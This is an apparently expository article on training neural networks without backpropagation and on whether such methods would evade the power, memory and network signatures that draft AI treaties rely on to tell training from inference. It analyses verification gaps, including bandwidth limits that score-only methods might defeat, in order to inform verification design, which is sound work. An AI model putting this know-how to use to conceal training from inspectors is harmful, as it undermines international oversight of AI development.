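# Training without backpropagation and the hardware signatures used to detect AI training

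## How ordinary training differs from inference, and which methods omit the difference

Almost all developers of modern neural networks train them with backpropagation. This algorithm works backwards from a network's output to its input, computing how a small change in each adjustable number would change the network's error. Some other training methods omit some or all of this computation. They include evolution strategies, which try random changes to the network and adjust it towards the ones that work better, and schemes in which each part of the network learns from its own signal.

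Several proposals for international agreements about AI would let the owners of AI chips keep running existing models but would limit the training of new ones. These proposals rely partly on physical measurement to tell the two activities apart. A chip that trains a model draws power, fills its memory and sends data over the network in a different pattern from a chip that only runs one. A workload signature is a measurable pattern that indicates what kind of computation is running. The signatures of training come from particular steps of the computation, so a training method that omits those steps may not produce the signatures.

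### One step of ordinary training

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, called parameters or weights, and applies a simple function to the result. A language model does this to tokens (words or fragments of words), and a large one has many billions of parameters. A forward pass runs data through all the layers to produce an output. Inference, the use of a trained model, consists only of forward passes. A language model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token, then the software picks one, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. The parameters don't change during inference.

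Training also starts with a forward pass, on a batch of text whose continuation the developer already has. Comparing the model's predictions with the real next tokens gives a single number, the loss, which is high when the model gave those tokens low probability. The backward pass then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that shows how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. An early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it, so the backward pass starts at the loss and uses the chain rule to work back one layer at a time.

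In a large run, many devices hold copies of the model, and each processes a share of the batch. Each device computes a different gradient, so the copies would drift apart if each applied only its own. An all-reduce prevents this by summing the gradients and giving every device the total. The optimizer then updates the parameters. In its simplest form, the update is θ ← θ − ηg, where θ is the parameters, g is the gradient and η is a small step size. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to scale each step. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a large run as thousands or millions of such updates over weeks or months.

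### Why training costs six operations where inference costs two

A layer whose weight matrix W has m rows and n columns has mn parameters. For each token, the layer takes a vector x with n entries and computes y = Wx. Each of the m outputs needs n multiplications and about n additions, so the layer performs about 2mn operations, or 2 per parameter. The forward pass of a whole model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N operations per token.

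In the backward pass the layer receives a vector g with m entries, the dependence of the loss on y. Two computations follow:

- The dependence of the loss on the layer's own parameters is the matrix gxᵀ. It has mn entries, each of them one multiplication and one addition to a running total over the batch, so it costs 2mn operations.
- The dependence of the loss on x, which the layer below needs for its own turn, is Wᵀg. This is another matrix-vector product and costs another 2mn.

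The backward pass therefore takes 4 operations per parameter per token, twice as many as the forward pass, so training takes 6 in total, compared with 2 for inference. The rule leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. It also leaves out the optimizer update, which takes a few operations per parameter but happens only once per batch, and a batch may contain millions of tokens. If the operator saves memory by discarding the forward pass's intermediate results and recomputing them later, training takes about 8 operations instead of 6.

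Legal limits on training are also set in operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By the rule of 6, a model with 10 billion parameters reaches that limit after about 17 trillion tokens. Inference on the same tokens would take a third of the operations, but a verifier who sees only how many operations a chip performs cannot tell training on one token from inference on three. The verifier also has to look at how the work is arranged in time and at the memory and network activity that accompanies it.

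### What each phase does to power, memory and the network

The forward pass consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip's arithmetic units busy and its power draw high. During training, the device must also store each layer's input x until the backward pass uses it, so memory use rises during the forward pass and falls during the backward pass. The backward pass does the same kind of arithmetic, but more of it, so its power draw should resemble that of a longer forward pass.

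The all-reduce creates observable network traffic. In plain data-parallel training, the devices must combine their gradients at every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, each gradient takes up 20 GB at two bytes per entry. The devices usually start combining gradients during the backward pass, since the last layers' gradients are ready first, and then they all wait until the sums are complete.

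The optimizer update moves a lot of data through memory but does only a few operations on each number, so the chip's arithmetic units sit partly idle. With Adam, a common arrangement takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the weight, two for the gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and four for each of two running averages. For a model with 10 billion parameters, that is 160 GB, and the update moves most of it through memory. Inference needs only 20 GB for the weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single NVIDIA H200, a data-center AI chip, and recorded it at 10 million samples per second. The update appeared as a brief, deep dip in power and distinguished training more than any other phase did. With only one chip, there was no all-reduce to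 record.

During inference, there is no correct answer to compare the output with and no intention to change the model. Inference therefore omits the backward pass that computes gradients, the all-reduce that sums them, and the update that writes changes to the parameters.

Inference also places varied demands on hardware. Reading a prompt (prefill) is dense arithmetic, much like the forward pass of training. Producing the answer one token at a time (decode) requires fetching all the weights for comparatively little arithmetic, so memory speed tends to limit it, as it limits the optimizer update. Inference can also generate heavy network traffic. When several chips share the layers of one model, they exchange intermediate results during the forward pass, and a single query to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with an 8,000-token prompt can require each chip to send up to 20 GB. Detecting training therefore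 requires a more specific signature than high power or heavy traffic.

### The methods that leave phases out

Zeroth-order optimization uses only values of the loss. In its two-point form, the device draws a random direction z, with one entry per parameter, and runs the forward pass twice, once with the parameters θ shifted slightly forwards along z and once with them shifted slightly backwards. The difference between the two losses estimates the slope in that direction, s = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / (2ε), and the update is θ ← θ − ηsz, where η is the learning rate.

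An evolution strategy (ES) is a zeroth-order method that scores a population of perturbed copies of the model before each update. A standard update is θ ← θ + (η/nσ) Σ Fᵢzᵢ, where n is the population size, σ scales the random perturbations zᵢ, and Fᵢ are the scores (higher is better). This moves the parameters towards the copies that scored well.

Forward-mode gradients also give the slope along one random direction, but the slope is exact because the method doesn't use a finite shift. The device computes the derivative during the forward pass. If a layer's parameters W move in direction V and its input x changes at rate ẋ, its output Wx changes at rate Vx + Wẋ. This adds two matrix products to the original Wx, so one direction takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. A full step of backpropagation takes the same number and yields every entry of the gradient.

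Local and forward-only learning gives each layer, or each small block of layers, its own training signal, such as the error of a small predictor attached to that layer. The layer still computes how its local signal depends on its own parameters, but sends nothing back to the layers below. In the simplest case, the term Wᵀg disappears and the count falls from 6 to about 4, plus the operations needed to compute the local signal.

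| | Forward pass | Backward pass | What devices must exchange when they share the work | Optimizer update | Operations per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | yes | none | intermediate results, if the model spans several chips | none | 2 |
| Ordinary training | yes | full | the gradient, one number per parameter | yes | 6 |
| Two-point zeroth-order | two | none | loss values | yes | 4 per direction |
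| Evolution strategy | one per copy | none | one score per copy | yes | 2 per copy |
| Forward-mode gradients | one, with derivative | none | one slope per direction | yes | about 6 per direction |
| Local learning | yes | short, within a layer or block | gradients of each layer | yes | about 4, plus the local signal |

The table's entries for exchange are minimums. Devices that generate the same random directions from a shared seed need to send each other only the scores, but devices that don't share seeds have to send much more. If a model is too large for one chip, the chips also have to exchange the intermediate results listed in the inference row, whatever the training method. Of these methods, local learning keeps the most features of ordinary training, because it still computes gradients and model copies trained on different data still have to combine them.

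Every training method has the same entry in the update column, because training means changing the parameters. A zeroth-order update may omit Adam's running averages and so move less data, but it still writes new values to the weights, whereas ordinary inference only reads them.

### The verification problem

The difference between training and inference matters for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty, intended for a coalition led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²² and cap the further training of existing models at 10²³. Running existing models would remain legal. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (the H100 is NVIDIA's predecessor to the H200) would have to be in a declared, monitored facility, so inspectors would spend their time in data centers full of permitted activity.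 The methods the draft lists include measuring power, heat and network traffic, and limiting the bandwidth between chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider such limits especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a very slow link to the outside, which can carry the tokens for inference but not the gradients for training. The margin is wide with backpropagation, because a token takes a few bytes and the gradient in the example above took 20 GB. It may not hold for a method that exchanges only scores, because a loss value also takes a few bytes. Scher and colleagues also make their own provision depend on the algorithm, saying that with "the algorithms of 2025" training needs far more bandwidth than inference.

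The draft's rules would be hard to avoid legally by using an unusual algorithm. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods", which covers evolution strategies as well as Adam. Runs above 10²² operations may use only techniques on an approved list, and the draft restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds. It is unclear whether an inspector would notice a training run that the operator had declared as inference.

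Shavit assumes gradient updates throughout and does not mention training without backpropagation, but he saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is running a training job, and he based his scheme on stored snapshots of the weights. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include optimization algorithms among the things that rules could cover. They split verification into checking that declared uses of computing power comply and checking that no undeclared uses exist, and they list predicting the physical signature of a declared workload as an unsolved problem. Checking declared work does not require knowing what training looks like, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a check fitted only to recordings of the declared work.

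No source found so far argues specifically that training without a backward pass could escape detection by workload signature. Scher and Thiergart come closest, observing that workload classification is closely tied to how AI is currently developed. Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements fit that observation. Their training recordings cover full fine-tuning, a variant that uses fewer resources by training small added matrices, and a variant that accumulates gradients over several batches before each update. All three use backpropagation, so the detector's 97% accuracy has been shown only for training that uses it.

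How much this should worry a verifier depends on whether the alternative methods can train a capable model. The answer may well differ between pretraining, which starts from random parameters and large amounts of data, and post-training, which adjusts a model that already works. Even a method that can train a capable model has a compute penalty, which is the compute it needs to reach a given result divided by what backpropagation needs for the same result. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. With a penalty of 100, the same chips would need about two centuries to match what backpropagation achieves with that many operations, and doing it in two years would take a hundred times as many chips. The compute penalty doesn't determine which hardware signatures remain. A slow method can still look like inference, and a method with no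 backward pass can still be detectable because it steadily rewrites the model's weights.

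## What theory says about learning from loss values alone

A forward pass yields one number, the loss, while a gradient has an entry for every parameter. Training from loss values alone means reconstructing the gradient from many loss measurements, and much of the theory of zeroth-order optimization is about how many are needed. In the worst case, each step that backpropagation would make takes roughly one measurement per parameter, which would rule out training a large model this way. Real neural networks may be far from this worst case, and how far is the main open question.

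### Estimating a gradient from random directions

Let d be the number of parameters, g the gradient, and N the number of random directions that the devices try before one update. Each direction z is a list of d independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the parameters move a short way along z, the loss changes at the rate s = g·z, the sum over all parameters of the gradient's entry times the direction's entry. The devices measure this slope from the change in loss, multiply each direction by its own slope, and average:

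ĝ = (1/N) Σ sᵢzᵢ

The estimate is right on average. Suppose a model has two parameters and only the first affects the loss, so that the gradient is g = (1, 0). The slope of the loss along a direction (z₁, z₂) is then z₁, and that direction contributes (z₁², z₁z₂) to the estimate. The first entry averages 1, and the second averages 0 because z₁ and z₂ are independent. In a single draw, though, the second entry is typically about as large as the first. In a model with a billion parameters, almost every entry of the estimate contains an error of this kind.

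The expected squared length of ĝ shows how large the total error is. It is an average over all N² pairs of directions:

- A direction paired with itself contributes s²|z|². If we turn the axes so that g lies along the first one, this equals |g|²z₁² times the sum of all d squared entries of z. The term z₁⁴ averages 3 and the other d − 1 terms average 1 each, so the contribution averages |g|²(d + 2).
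- Two different directions are independent, and each contributes g on average, so their product averages |g|².

N of the pairs consist of a direction and itself, and the other N(N − 1) consist of two different directions. The expected squared length is therefore |g|²[1 + (d + 1)/N]. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) derive nearly the same expression for directions of fixed length, with d − 1 in place of d + 1.

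The part of the estimate ĝ that points along the true gradient g has an average length of |g|, and nearly all the rest is error at right angles to g. The squared alignment (the squared cosine of the angle between ĝ and g) is therefore about N/(N + d + 1).

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) pretrained a language model with populations as large as N = 1,048,576. For a much larger model, with d = 1 billion parameters, that N would give a squared alignment of about 0.001, so error would make up 99.9% of the estimate's squared length. A squared alignment of one half would take about a billion directions.

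### From alignment to compute

Squared alignment also measures how much progress an update can guarantee. If the curvature of the loss is at most ℓ in every direction, a step of size η along the estimate lowers the loss on average by at least η|g|² − ½ℓη²|ĝ|², where |ĝ|² stands for its expected value. A long, noisy estimate makes the second term large, so the step must be small. With the best η, the guaranteed decrease is |g|²/(2ℓ) times the squared alignment. In the example, about 955 updates guarantee as much progress as one update with the true gradient.

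Each of those updates also takes a lot of compute. If all members of the population see the same batch, each needs one forward pass, which takes a third of the compute of a backpropagation step, and they can share one extra pass for the unperturbed model's loss. One update with N directions so takes as much compute as N/3 backpropagation steps, or about 350,000 in the example. Multiplying this by the number of updates gives a compute penalty of (N + d + 1)/3, or about 334 million.

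As long as N is much smaller than d, the penalty is about d/3 regardless of population size. A larger population reduces the number of sequential updates, but the total compute stays the same.

One way to avoid the apparent waste of evaluating a million members on the same text is to give each member its own batch. The gradient on one batch equals g plus noise from the choice of text. Let B be the average squared length of this noise divided by |g|². With backpropagation, averaging over N batches reduces the noise and gives a squared alignment of N/(N + B). With random directions, each member measures the slope of its own batch's loss along its direction, and the estimator enlarges the noise by the same factor as the signal. This adds (d + 2)B|g|²/N to the estimate's squared length, and the squared alignment falls to N/(N + d + 1 + (d + 2)B).

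If B is 1,000 and d is a billion, backpropagation reaches a squared alignment of one half after 1,000 batches, while random directions need about a trillion batches. The factor d remains because it now multiplies the noise in the data as well. Since some batches are harder than others, the members can no longer share a baseline loss, so each has to run its batch twice. This raises the compute penalty to about 2d/3.

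### Why backpropagation avoids the factor

Backpropagation computes all d entries of the gradient with a small multiple of the computation needed for the loss itself. The product of n numbers, which takes n − 1 multiplications to compute, shows how this is possible. Its derivative with respect to any one number is the product of all the others, so computing each derivative separately would take about n² multiplications. A program that stores the running products from the left and from the right can combine them to get all n derivatives in about 3n multiplications. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) give this example in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, their survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, and note that backpropagation arrives at such a procedure automatically.

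Under the cheap-gradient principle, if a function takes T elementary operations to compute, the function and its whole gradient can be computed together in at most C·T operations, where C doesn't depend on the number of parameters. This is possible because the backward pass handles each link between two operations only once. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits the observation to Phil Wolfe and cites Andreas Griewank for the principle. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved a version for polynomials in 1983, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states with a constant of 5. Gasnikov and colleagues give the constant as 3, but they count only multiplications and divisions between non-constant quantities, so their figure isn't comparable with the 5. The earlier count of 6 operations for training against 2 for inference is an example of the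 same principle.

The principle helps only someone who has access to the program that computes the function. Engineers who tune a physical device or a closed simulator may have only its outputs, and zeroth-order methods suit them well. A data center operator has the whole network. An operator who trains it from loss values to avoid the backward pass gives up a complete gradient, which the same chips could produce with as much computation as three forward passes.

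### Exact slopes have the same variance

Forward-mode gradients seem to avoid the limits of learning from loss values alone, because their slopes are exact. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022) prove in *Gradients without Backpropagation* that a random direction multiplied by the exact slope of the loss along it equals the gradient on average.

The formula is still sz. The calculation of the squared length above already assumed an exact slope, so the error there comes entirely from the choice of direction. Forward mode removes only the small additional error caused by the finite size of a perturbation. Baydin and colleagues point out that running forward mode once for each parameter can produce the exact gradient, but this again multiplies the computation by d.

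Choosing better random directions helps very little. *Can Forward Gradient Match Backpropagation?* (2023) reports a proof by Gabriel Belouze that the best unbiased estimate uses directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. These directions have a fixed length, so the factor for one direction falls from d + 2 to d. For a model with a billion parameters, that is a reduction of two parts in a billion.

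A more promising idea is to choose directions likely to lie near the gradient. In *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation*, Wang, Markou and Campbell (2025) write that existing forward-mode estimators struggle beyond small networks because of their variance, and that earlier attempts to reduce it introduced significant bias, an error that doesn't average out. Their method uses information about the network's layers to pick directions. They report promising results that improve as networks get wider, and say the method has the potential to scale to larger networks.

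### Limits on any method

The factor of d might be a weakness of this particular estimator. Mathematicians have tested that possibility mostly on convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima. Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny analysed the random-direction estimator for such functions. Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, the starting point is within a distance R of the minimum, and we want to come within ε of the lowest value. As Gasnikov and colleagues state the result, the basic method needs on the order of dLR²/ε loss values, and an accelerated version needs about d√(LR²/ε). The corresponding gradient methods need on the order of LR²/ε and √(LR²/ε) gradients, so in both cases the number of loss values is about d times the number of gradients.

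These figures are upper bounds, which leaves room for a cleverer algorithm. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, closed most of that room for problems with random data. In their setting, the algorithm draws a sample and observes the loss at points of its choice:

| What the algorithm observes for each sample | Samples needed to come within ε of the minimum |
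|---|---|
| The gradient | about 1/ε² |
| The loss at m points, with m between 2 and d | about d/(mε²) |
| The loss at one point | about d²/ε² |

They proved that no algorithm can improve on the d/(mε²) rate by more than a constant factor. Evaluating more points per sample reduces the number of samples needed, but the total number of evaluations stays at about d/ε², just as total compute stayed the same with a larger population above. The proof's hard cases are linear functions, which are among the simplest losses. For a linear function, two loss values give the exact slope between the points, so the same limit applies to forward-mode gradients.

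Gasnikov and colleagues caution that this result doesn't carry over directly to a fixed function whose values the algorithm can observe without noise. *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for that case. Any successful algorithm needs on the order of d·min(d, √(LR²/ε)) values, even if it adapts its queries to earlier answers, uses randomness and has unlimited computing power for everything else. The bound is capped at d² because a quadratic function has about d²/2 coefficients, and an algorithm can recover all of them from that many values.

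The theorem also gives a simple minimum of 5d/16 loss values for a function with d parameters. The loosest accuracy it covers is ε = LR²/32, which standard theory guarantees plain gradient descent will reach within 60 steps. To reach the same accuracy on a function with a billion parameters, an algorithm that uses only loss values needs at least 312 million of them.

Lower bounds of this kind mean that every algorithm fails on some function in the class. They also hold for any larger class, including one with non-convex functions, because an algorithm that handled the larger class would handle the convex functions too. They don't show that a language model's loss is one of the hard functions, and known structure can make the problem much easier. For example, Dorn and colleagues find that the factor for smooth functions falls from d to √d if the absolute values of the minimizing parameters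 sum to at most R, which is a tighter restriction than a straight-line distance of R. For a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000.

### The effective-dimension reply

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters using MeZO, their two-point zeroth-order method. Worst-case bounds had made this look impossible, and they wrote their theory to explain it. They also found that training only a small subset of the parameters did not substantially speed up MeZO, whereas it would have if the slowdown were proportional to the number of trained parameters.

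Their explanation starts from the step-size argument above, which treats error in every direction as equally harmful. If the loss is flat along some direction, an error there does no damage. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix that records the curvature of the loss in every direction. The harm from a noisy step is then ½η²ĝᵀHĝ, and averaging over the random directions shows that the expected value of ĝᵀHĝ is at most

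ℓ|g|²[1 + (r + 1)/N], where r = (sum of the curvatures) / (largest curvature)

This is the earlier expression with r in place of d. Malladi and colleagues call r the effective rank, and it serves here as the effective dimension. If the loss curves equally in all directions, r equals d. If it curves equally along 1,000 directions and is flat along the rest, r is 1,000, no matter how many parameters the model has.

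With an effective dimension of 1,000, the example changes completely:

| Directions per update | Progress per update, effective dimension 1 billion | Compute penalty | Progress per update, effective dimension 1,000 | Compute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001% | 333 million | 9% | 370 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 333 million | 50% | 670 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 334 million | 99.9% | 350,000 |
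| 1 billion | 50% | 667 million | nearly 100% | 333 million |

Progress is the guaranteed decrease in loss as a share of the decrease the true gradient guarantees, when all members see the same batch. The squared alignment for 1,048,576 directions is 0.001 in both cases. The estimate contains as much error as before, but with an effective dimension of 1,000, almost all of it lies where the loss is flat. A population much larger than the effective dimension then wastes compute, because the first few thousand directions achieve most of the possible progress.

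The theorem assumes that a matrix with effective rank r bounds the curvature everywhere a single update could reach. Under this assumption, Malladi and colleagues show that each step's progress shrinks in proportion to r/N instead of d/N. To turn this into a rate for a whole training run, they also assume that the gradient is large wherever the loss is far above its minimum, and that the gradient noise fades as the loss approaches the minimum.

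They did not measure r, because that would take too much computation for a large language model. They rely on earlier studies of trained networks, in which a few curvatures are outliers and the rest cluster near zero, and on evidence that fine-tuning can succeed within fewer than 200 dimensions. They take the number of outliers as an upper bound on r, but the bound holds only if the remaining curvatures add up to a negligible amount. A billion directions, each with a hundred-thousandth of the largest curvature, would add 10,000 to r. Gasnikov and colleagues likewise describe effective dimension as a hypothesis about why MeZO works.

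The argument also compares zeroth-order training with plain gradient descent, but developers usually pretrain with Adam, which rescales its steps and can make faster progress along directions where the loss is relatively flat. To get the same benefit, a zeroth-order method would have to rescale its steps too, and errors in those directions would begin to matter. In the extreme case, a rescaling that made all curvatures equal would bring the effective dimension back to d. A small r therefore doesn't guarantee a small penalty relative to the best available form of backpropagation.

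Noise in the data creates a similar difficulty. The theorem compares guarantees that assume noise always falls in the steepest direction. If the noise were instead spread evenly over all directions, most of it would fall where the loss is flat and do little harm to ordinary gradient descent. Measuring slopes along random directions enlarges that noise by a factor of about d, so when noise dominates, the penalty relative to backpropagation is again about d. The penalty depends on r only if the gradient noise is concentrated in the same few directions as the curvature.

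The assumption of a low effective rank is most doubtful at random initialization, where pretraining starts. Malladi and colleagues assume that the model has already trained for many steps on the fine-tuning objective. They justify this by using prompts that make the new task resemble pretraining, and report that MeZO works only with such prompts. A randomly initialized model has no earlier training for a prompt to draw on, and none of the evidence they cite for a low effective rank comes from that stage. Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining needs large populations and consider two-point methods unsuitable for it. A higher effective dimension early in training would explain this, but so would noisier data, and they did not separate the two explanations.

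Even a short early phase could use most of the compute. Suppose the effective dimension were 10 million during the first 1% of the updates that backpropagation would need, and 1,000 after that. The average over the run would be about 101,000, and the first 1% would account for 99% of the compute. An estimate of r from a finished model is therefore a poor guide to the compute needed to train that model from scratch.

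### Large models and small perturbations

Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions on the loss, the expected update of an evolution strategy approaches the ordinary gradient as d grows, provided that σ, the scale of the perturbations, shrinks faster than d^(−1/2). For a billion parameters, d^(−1/2) is about 0.00003. This theorem may seem to remove the problem of dimension.

The threshold comes from the length of the whole perturbation, which is about σ√d. If σ stays fixed while the model grows, the perturbed copies move further from the original, and their losses carry less information about the slope at the original. If σ shrinks faster than d^(−1/2), the copies get closer to the original and the loss between them becomes nearly linear, which Sarkar and colleagues call linearization. If σ shrinks at exactly the threshold rate, the expected update can retain effects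 of higher-order curvature. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update grows without limit for some smooth functions.

They prove a similar result for EGGROLL, their version of an evolution strategy, under stricter smoothness conditions. EGGROLL saves computation by using simpler perturbations. In practice σ can't be arbitrarily small, because the differences in loss eventually become smaller than the rounding error.

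The theorem concerns the expected update, which is the average over infinitely many perturbations. A real update uses only N of them, and linearization does not reduce the resulting sampling error. When the loss is linear over the range of the perturbations, the devices measure exact slopes, and the squared alignment is again N/(N + d + 1). With a billion parameters and 1,048,576 directions, it remains 0.001 however small σ becomes. If a developer enlarges the model and keeps the population size fixed, the expected update gets closer to the gradient, but each actual update points further away from it. To keep the same alignment, the population has to grow in proportion to d. It can grow more slowly than d without losing progress only if the effective dimension also does.

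## Experiments that pretrain models with evolution strategies and zeroth-order methods

Early experiments with evolution strategies stayed small, because running a large population of different copies of a model took a lot of computing resources. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used an evolution strategy with a population of up to 1,440 for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. DeepZero, a method from 2023, shifts one parameter at a time instead of using random directions, and records the change in loss, which gives one entry of the gradient. A complete gradient would take about one forward pass per parameter, so DeepZero measures only some of the entries. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) cites DeepZero as a method that trains deep networks from scratch.

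EGGROLL, which Sarkar and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, raised the population to over a million on a single GPU. Its pretraining experiment is the best-known evidence that an evolution strategy can train a language model from random parameters.

### How EGGROLL runs a million copies at once

For a layer whose weight matrix W has m rows and n columns, a standard evolution strategy gives each copy of the model its own matrix E of mn random numbers and computes (W + σE)x. If m and n are both 8,192, each copy needs 67 million random numbers for that layer. The chip uses each number for a single multiplication, so it spends most of its time moving numbers through memory.

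EGGROLL makes each E from two short random lists, a with m entries and b with n entries. The entry of E in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ, so E = abᵀ. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of b, which means that its rank, the number of independent rows, is one. A copy now needs 16,384 random numbers for the layer instead of 67 million. One update has three steps:

1. The chip computes (W + σabᵀ)x as Wx + σ(b·x)a. The first term uses the same W for every copy, so the chip can stack the inputs of all the copies and multiply them by W in one large operation, as it does when it serves many users at once. The second term adds about 0.03% to the arithmetic at this width.
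2. Each copy gets a score, which in pretraining is the log-probability it gave to the real next characters. The copies come in pairs with opposite perturbations, +E and −E. Both members of a pair read the same text, so the difficulty of the text cancels when the device subtracts one score from the other.
3. The devices regenerate the random lists from shared seeds, multiply each perturbation by its score and add up the results. This sum, Σ Fᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ, is itself one matrix multiplication. The devices scale it by the learning rate and add it to W.

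The sum can have a much higher rank than any single perturbation. Suppose one copy has a = b = (1, 0) and another has a = b = (0, 1). The first perturbation changes only the top left entry of a two-by-two matrix and the second changes only the bottom right entry, so their sum has rank two. The update can have full rank if there are at least as many independent directions as the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is fewer. The largest population in Sarkar and colleagues' pretraining experiment supplied far more directions than that.

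The simpler perturbations reduce accuracy only slightly. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated the sampling error for a single m × n matrix when the loss is linear over the range of the perturbations. The squared error is proportional to mn + 1 with dense perturbations, and rank-one perturbations add 2(m + n + 1) to that term. The increase is 0.098% at a width of 4,096. By the same formula, it is 1.6% at a width of 256, the width of the model that Sarkar and colleagues pretrained.

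Kaya and Hashemi also found a bias that a larger population doesn't remove. If the loss is more complicated than a quadratic over the range of the perturbations, the average update can point away from the gradient. They constructed a function for which this update pushes the parameters away from the best point. The bias shrinks roughly with σ², so it stays small when the perturbations are small. Their variant of EGGROLL compares each copy with the average of the others, so it gets one direction from each forward pass instead of one from each pair. This halves the squared error for the same number of forward passes, a useful improvement but a small one compared with a factor of d.

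### The pretraining experiment

Sarkar and colleagues chose a model that would be awkward to train with backpropagation. Its weights are eight-bit integers (int8) between −127 and 127, and all its arithmetic uses integers. It has no activation functions, the simple functions that usually follow each matrix multiplication. Its only nonlinearity comes from integer operations such as clipping, which caps results that are too large for eight bits. The recurrent model reads text one character at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read. It has 6 layers of width 256 and, by the formula in the paper's appendix, 4,856,064 parameters.

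Whole-number weights need a different update rule. For each pair of copies, the device records only which copy scored better, as +1, −1, or 0 for a tie. It forms the weighted sum as before and compares each entry with a threshold. If an entry is large enough, the corresponding weight moves one whole step up or down. Otherwise, the weight stays the same. The threshold rises during training, so by the thousandth update, only about 6% of the weights change each time. The method keeps no running averages like those Adam uses.

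Sarkar and colleagues trained on text from MiniPile, a public collection of documents. For each update, the copies read 16 sequences of 100 characters, and their recurrent state carried over to the next 100. The population sizes tested were 2 and every power of 4 from 4 to 1,048,576. They measured the result in bits per byte, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next character. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible bytes scores 8.

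The largest population gave the best test loss, 3.40 bits per byte, which is equivalent to choosing among about 10.6 equally likely characters. Sarkar and colleagues compared this model with a Transformer, the architecture of most current language models, that had the same number of layers and width. They trained the Transformer in 32-bit floating point by backpropagation with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the gradient without Adam's running averages. It reached 3.58 bits per byte with the same number of sequences per update.

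EGGROLL's largest population used far more computation than the baseline. Its 1,048,576 copies shared 16 sequences, so 65,536 copies processed each one. The baseline needed 16 forward passes per update, one per sequence. If the sequences were equally long, EGGROLL ran 65,536 times as many forward passes per update. Assuming 2 operations per parameter for a forward pass and 6 for a full step of backpropagation, EGGROLL did about 21,800 times as much arithmetic for models of equal size.

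Sarkar and colleagues put the ratio in GPU-hours at only about 180. Much of the difference probably comes from how well each method uses the chip. Running sixteen sequences through such a small model leaves most of a modern GPU idle, while running a million copies keeps it busy. Int8 arithmetic is also faster than 32-bit arithmetic. In an earlier version of the experiment, they processed 10 million characters a second on one H100. At that speed, an update with the largest population takes about 10 seconds and uses 1,600 characters of new text.

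### A weak baseline

The two models differ in architecture, number format, optimizer and training method, so the experiment doesn't show that the evolution strategy caused the 0.18-bit advantage. The models had equal amounts of text, but the evolution strategy used 180 times the GPU-hours. With that much compute, the baseline could have used a larger model, bigger batches or many more updates. Sarkar and colleagues present the result as evidence that extra compute can substitute for data when data is scarce, and as proof that integer-only models can be trained. The result supports both claims better than it supports a general advantage over backpropagation.

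A loss of 3.58 is also poor for backpropagation. Chaubard and colleagues used backpropagation to train a recurrent model with 8.3 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and reached 1.46 bits per byte, equivalent to choosing among fewer than 3 equally likely characters. The losses aren't strictly comparable because the texts differ, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of two bits per character. EGGROLL did slightly better than a baseline that had learned much less than a small model can.

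The 1.46 figure also comes from a tiny model. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters, and none of these experiments compares an evolution strategy with a model of that size.

### Why a population of two did much worse

With a population of 2, both copies read all 16 sequences, and the device compares how well they did. This single comparison has three possible outcomes and is the only information used to adjust 4.86 million weights. The largest population supplies 524,288 comparisons per update. If we ignore noise from the text and the information lost by keeping only signs, the formula for squared alignment gives about 0.0000002 for one direction and about 0.1 for 524,288. Updates from the largest population therefore followed the gradient fairly well, while those from the smallest were almost random.

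The comparison between populations held the text constant, so it also used unequal compute. A population of 2 ran 32 forward passes per update, and the largest population ran 32,768 times as many. In theory, a small population can make up for noisy updates by taking many more of them with smaller steps. Integer weights make this harder because the smallest possible change to a weight is one whole step, about a sixteenth of the typical size of an initial weight. Updates can then be made smaller only by changing fewer weights. The number format, as well as the population size, may therefore have contributed to the poor result for a population of 2.

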